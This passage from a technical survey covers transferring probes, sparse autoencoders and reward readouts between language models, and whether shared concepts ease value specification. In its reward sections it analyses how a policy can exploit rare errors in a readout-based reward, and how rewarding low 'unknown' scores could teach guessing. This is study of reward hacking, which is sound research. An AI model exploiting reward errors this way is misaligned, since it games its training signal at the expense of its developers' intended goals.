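Sadeghi and Becker also tried the best-fitting rotation, which can't stretch some directions more than others. It carried probes about as well as the more flexible maps in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% under the more flexible maps.

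### Features moved between model sizes

A sparse autoencoder needs both rules at once, because the rows of its encoder matrix work like probes and the columns of its decoder matrix like steering vectors. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole autoencoders from a smaller model to a larger one. With the maps M and N from above, an encoder Wₑ and decoder W_d become

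Wₑ → Wₑ N

W_d → M W_d

In effect, this maps the larger model's activations down to the smaller model, applies the original autoencoder there, and maps the result back up. Chen and colleagues trained M and N together and added a penalty when one failed to undo the other.

They used pairs of models from the same family: Pythia-70m and 160m, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To check the maps, they fed mapped activations from one model into the later layers of the other and measured how well the second model predicted text. GPT-2 medium had a loss of 3.08 with mapped activations from GPT-2 small, compared with 2.77 on its own. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.07 on its own. The larger model could use the smaller one's activations, but a linear map can't supply what the smaller model hadn't computed.

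The moved autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than autoencoders trained on the larger model. One reason is that they can only detect and write features in a space with at most as many dimensions as the smaller model's width, so an autoencoder from Pythia-70m covers at most 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160m. Still, training that started from the moved autoencoders reached a similar quality with about 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the map.

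Chen and colleagues also transferred ordinary probes. For eight classification tasks, they fitted a probe on Pythia-70m's full activations, then applied it to Pythia-160m's activations after mapping them down to the smaller model's space. It did about as well as a probe fitted on Pythia-160m itself. Steering vectors transferred less reliably, as Sadeghi and Becker also found. A vector that made one Gemma model reply in a particular language worked well in the other for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages.

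To find out which features transfer between models, researchers had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed a feature as structural if it was active in every version of a sentence, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and as semantic otherwise. Structural features kept their role fairly consistently when moved from GPT-2 small to medium, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. An average transfer score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a probe for one particular concept will transfer.

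All these pairs share a tokenizer and training data, so the results concern differences in size more than independent training. The results are consistent with the idea that larger models keep most of what smaller ones represent and add to it, but they don't show that two large models are more alike than two small ones.

### New labels

Refitting the probe on labelled examples from the target model is the most reliable method. On GPT-OSS, where probes carried over from other models failed at mathematics, refitting on 1,000 labelled solutions gave an AUROC of 0.785, and doubling the number of solutions added only 0.002. But success after refitting is only weak evidence that the two models are alike.

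A developer can carry a probe to a new model without new labels, but may still need some to check whether it works there. Bakker and Louizos looked for a measure that would predict, without labels, whether a safety probe would transfer between two models. CKA did not predict this reliably. How closely the two models agreed on the angles among the anchors had a rank correlation of only 0.146 with the carried probes' AUROC, and the 95% interval included zero.

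### The kind of agreement behind these results

Raw probes carried between Llama and Mistral show that the two models do not share coordinates. Anchored probes need only similar angles. To measure that similarity, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which in the target model and had an algorithm match the 600 anchors of two models using only the angles among them. The algorithm matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching.

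For pairs of models from the same family, the algorithm matched 20.6% of the anchors on BeaverTails and 46.8% on Toxic-chat, compared with only 10.3% and 5.3% for pairs from different families. Independently trained models therefore have recognisably similar angles, but most anchors are not distinctive enough, or not placed similarly enough, for the algorithm to identify them.

The angles also differ in scale between models. This barely affected linear probes, but small neural networks used as probes scored only 0.577 and 0.629 on the two safety collections after transfer. Their scores rose to 0.765 and 0.780 when the researchers standardised the target's angles using the means and standard deviations of its own anchors. This adjustment would have been unnecessary if the models strictly shared a geometry.

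The best explanation for the successful transfers is that the models' representations approximately match, up to a rotation, in the part that the probes read. The fitted rotations of Sadeghi and Becker support this. Neither study's results require the models to agree on every distance, and the failures on GPT-OSS and on TruthfulQA show that the match does not cover every property a model represents.

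These experiments provide little evidence that the match improves with scale. Bakker and Louizos's only test across a wide range of sizes used related Llama models. Scores in that test rose with the size of the target model, not with the similarity between the two models. Testing the effect of scale would require pairs of independently trained models at several sizes, with the same data and tasks, and probes for properties that do not depend on how often the target model answers correctly.

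## Using one model's features to reward another

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward function mistakenly gives a bad output a high score, training makes outputs like it more likely too. A probe used only for monitoring can also misjudge an output, but its mistakes don't change the network that produced it.

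Many reward functions are readouts. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a standard reward model as a language model whose output matrix is replaced by a single weight vector w. The reward is w·h, where h is the activations at the last token. Moving w to another network raises the same coordinate problem as moving a probe, and the scores must also meet a higher standard.

### Selection at the extremes

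Suppose a transferred reward correlates at 0.8 with the score its designer intended, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The simplest way to optimise the transferred reward is to generate n outputs and keep the one that scores highest. With 100 random outputs, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An output with a transferred score of s has an expected intended score of 0.8s, so the selected output has an average intended score of 2.0. Selecting by the intended score would give an average of 2.5.

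The loss stays at a fifth however many samples we draw, but only because the errors are Gaussian too. Suppose instead that the transferred score equals the intended score plus an independent error, which is +7.5 for 0.5% of outputs, −7.5 for another 0.5%, and zero for the rest. The correlation is still exactly 0.8. The table gives the average intended score of the selected output.

| Samples | Gaussian errors | Rare, large errors |
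|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

With 100 samples, there is a 39% chance that at least one has the large positive error, and that output then wins almost regardless of its quality. With 1,000 samples, there are about five such outputs, and the winner is the best of them.

The errors in this example have a maximum size, so drawing far more samples would eventually help again. If they instead follow a power law, with no maximum, the winner's intended score falls back towards the average of 0 as n grows. An error large enough to produce a score of 50 is almost as common as one large enough for 48, so being good barely raises an output's chance of winning.

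A test on ordinary outputs would not reveal this problem, because the readout with rare errors ranks 99% of outputs perfectly and would probably have the higher AUROC. Carried probes lose more performance when false alarms have to be rare, which suggests that their errors matter most in the tail.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified kind of policy, wrong rewards barely affect training if they are given to outputs the policy almost never produces at the start. The longer training lasts, the rarer these outputs must be. If their feature vectors have length at most 1, each extra unit of training time in the proof lowers the permitted starting probability by a factor of about 22,000. This condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary. Longer training does, however, give wrong rewards for rare outputs more opportunity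 to affect the policy.

Shang and colleagues also show that some reward errors help. Scoring a mediocre output too low, for example, can stop the policy from settling on it. Whether an error is harmful therefore depends on the policy. This is a particular problem for a transferred reward, because an error in scoring outputs that network A almost never writes could go unnoticed with A but mislead network B if B writes them often.

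### Magnitudes

A monitor needs only a ranking and a threshold, but a reward often adds several scores together, so the trade-offs between them depend on their scale. Suppose one reply scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and another scores 0 for safety and 0.8 for helpfulness. The first gets the higher reward, 1 to 0.8. If transferring the safety readout to another model halves its scores, the second gets the higher reward, 0.8 to 0.5, even though the readout still ranks the replies correctly for safety and its AUROC is unchanged.

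Even within one family of models, a more accurate probe can provide a worse reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, the policy, to answer science questions using rewards from probes on four sizes of Qwen3. Each frozen Qwen3 model processed a question, the policy's answer and one grading criterion, and a linear probe on its activations estimated whether the answer met the criterion. GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probes and graded the finished policies. Before training, the policy scored 0.232.

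| Model under the probe | Probe's agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The agreement figures are macro-F1 scores, which give met and unmet criteria equal weight. They come from probes fitted on more data than those used as rewards, so the comparison is approximate. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers a score near the maximum. Their training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question, so it learns little when all the scores are similar.

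### A representation that changes during training

Optimising against a probe can change what the probe measures, because training shifts the activations it reads even when the policy doesn't learn to fool it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked sparse autoencoder features while a model trained on mathematics problems. The features that grew most closely in step with the reward mainly detected paragraph breaks, new lines and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. If a transferred readout accidentally gave such a feature some weight, its score would rise steadily as the formatting changed.

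The outputs change as well, so the readout has to work on text unlike what it was fitted to. In *PAIR* (2026), reward models fitted on one set of agent tasks scored answers to a different kind of question. Those that used attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) ranked near the top of 16 methods, while those that used only hidden states, the activations probes normally take as input, ranked in the middle.

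### Rewards from a frozen reader

Developers can keep the representation fixed by reading the reward from a network they aren't training. Xie and colleagues had the policy write text, a frozen reader process it, and a probe score the reader's activations. The policy and the reader can differ in width, coordinates and even tokenizer, because only text passes between them.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, Gemma-3-12B, as the reader. One set of probes flagged likely false claims in the policy's answers. The policy then had to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and further probes rewarded good retractions and corrections. The reward probes were trained to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model with access to web search. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an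 estimated $344,000 for querying Gemini each time.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

The share of successful corrections kept rising as these probes chose among more candidates, up to 256, so large errors in the probes' scores had not come to dominate the selection. However, the evaluation used much the same Gemini prompts and tools that had produced the probes' labels, so it could have missed mistakes that the probes had learned from Gemini.

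A reader can also judge answers from other model families. *MASPRM* (2025) trained a reward model on text from Qwen agents and used it, unchanged, to guide a search over answers from Llama agents. Accuracy was 8.7 to 13.0 percentage points higher than when the agents' own probabilities guided the search. A reader can still do worse on unfamiliar writing. The score of Xie and colleagues' 1.7B probe dropped from 0.835 to 0.741 on answers by Mistral and OLMo models.

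A frozen reader can score a policy's text even if the two models don't represent anything alike, but it can score only that text. To reward a policy for believing its own claims, a designer has to compute the reward from the policy's own activations, and a fixed readout of those activations depends on their coordinates.

### Value signals in a policy's own activations

A policy's activations contain information about how well it is doing. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small neural networks to predict from a model's hidden state whether its final answer would be correct. Fewer than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates, which they named "value neurons", were enough. The predictions' AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks before the response began, and was mostly above 0.8 once it was complete.

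Xu and colleagues describe value neurons as transferable across models, but they tested this only on Qwen-2.5-7B and two models fine-tuned from it. They fitted a separate probe on each model and compared which coordinates the probes relied on. The base model and each fine-tuned model shared about 45% of their top 1% of coordinates, compared with 1% by chance. This is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves many coordinates in place, but it doesn't show that one model's probe gives useful scores on another, or that models with separate training histories share coordinates. They also found value neurons in Llama and Phi models, but they fitted new probes to find them. They expect that a probe may need refreshing once the policy has changed substantially.

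In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe on the policy's hidden states to predict its expected reward on each problem. The predictions stayed accurate throughout training, but the probe was updated at every step. Those updates used real rewards from automatic checkers, and a designer who has such rewards doesn't need one transferred from another model.

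Choi and colleagues' probe also had a less demanding use than providing a reward. It supplied a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from the real reward to make learning less noisy. A poor baseline slows learning but doesn't change its goal, as long as the baseline is independent of the response being scored. To ensure this independence, they predicted the baseline for each response from a second, independent response. When they let the probe read the same response instead, the policy's average score in mathematics was 40.7 rather than 50.1, so a signal from the policy's own activations can bias training even when it is used only as a baseline.

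Prasad and colleagues come closer to rewarding a policy on its own activations. After training, they moved their reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained policy and used them to choose among 32 candidates. The success rates hardly changed. However, this was a single training run of 360 steps, and the policy was trained from the same model they had fitted the probes on. The reward during training also came only from the frozen copy's activations on the policy's text, never from the policy's own activations.

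### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that fits a reward on one model's features, applies it to the activations of an independently trained model, and uses it to train that second model. Prasad and colleagues remark that the model supplying the features could differ from the policy, but they didn't try it. Xie and colleagues come closest, but they compute the features from the reader model's activations rather than those of the model being trained.

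A researcher could feasibly fit a reward on Llama-3.1-8B, transfer it to Mistral-7B with anchors or a fitted map, freeze it, and train Mistral against it while an independent judge graded the results. Comparing this with a reward fitted directly on Mistral would separate problems caused by the transfer from the ordinary risks of training against a readout. Transferring a raw weight vector would hardly be worth trying, since raw probes transferred between these two models were no better than guessing on most tasks.

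Existing results give some reason to expect an anchored or mapped reward to work at first, but less reason to expect it to keep working. The anchor angles or the map would describe Mistral before training, and steering vectors already transfer less well than probes.

### Whether shared concepts make values easier to specify

Some alignment researchers hope convergence will make it easier to give a new model good values. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many kinds of learner will form roughly the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. If so, a capable model would acquire a concept of human values just by learning to predict people. Designers would only have to find that concept and direct training towards it, which should be easier than building it from scratch.

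Critics argued in 2026 that this conclusion doesn't follow. They say models converge because their architectures have similar biases and because they learn from photographs that people chose to take and texts that people chose to write. These are features of current training that developers could change. They add that physics uses different concepts at different scales, often with no smooth transition between them, so more varied data need not lead to a single set of concepts.

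Both sides accept that today's models share many concepts. Measurements support this for common categories, but much less for exact distances or rare words. The critics' prediction about very different training data is plausible but hard to test while most large models train on the same internet data. Their argument from physics seems less relevant to values, which mostly concern people and everyday events at a single scale. The premise of shared concepts may be true enough to be useful for models that learn mainly from human data, but it becomes less certain as models learn more from other sources, such as their own trial and error.

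The hope also requires that models with the same concepts can easily be given the same values, and the evidence for this is less encouraging. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based models concerned relationships, such as "Love", and none concerned individual achievement or independence. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement or independence, such as "Freedom".

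The same difference was present in the underlying language models before any reward training. It also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data. Llama and Gemma surely both represent love and freedom, but they rank them differently. Preference data probably contains few one-word answers to questions like these, so the original model's ranking can persist. These reward models gave different answers the highest scores even though each had a readout fitted to its own network, an advantage a fixed readout would not have.

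The difference persisted in larger models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Love" and "Freedom" in 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" than Gemma in every pair, and the gap generally widened as either model grew. This result comes from one question and two words. The measure also gives more weight to probable answers, so the gap may have widened partly because larger models put most of their probability on a single answer.

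Designers would also have to find the concept in the new model. Convergence would help, because anchors or a fitted map could replace a new set of labels for each model. But someone still has to label examples of the value in at least one model, and the labels may capture something other than what their name suggests. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, 68% to 92% of the "unknown" examples were questions the model had declined to answer. A reward for low "unknown" scores could therefore teach a model to guess rather than to know more.

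Finally, training has to optimise for the concept without exploiting errors in the readout, and convergence could make this harder. One defence is to average rewards from several models, but this helps less as models converge, because they are more likely to share errors. If four readouts each correlate at 0.8 with the intended score and their errors are Gaussian and independent, their average correlates at 0.94, but it stays at 0.8 if all four make the same errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested groups of reward models, including groups whose members had been pretrained separately, and found that averaging reduced the exploitation of errors but did not eliminate it.
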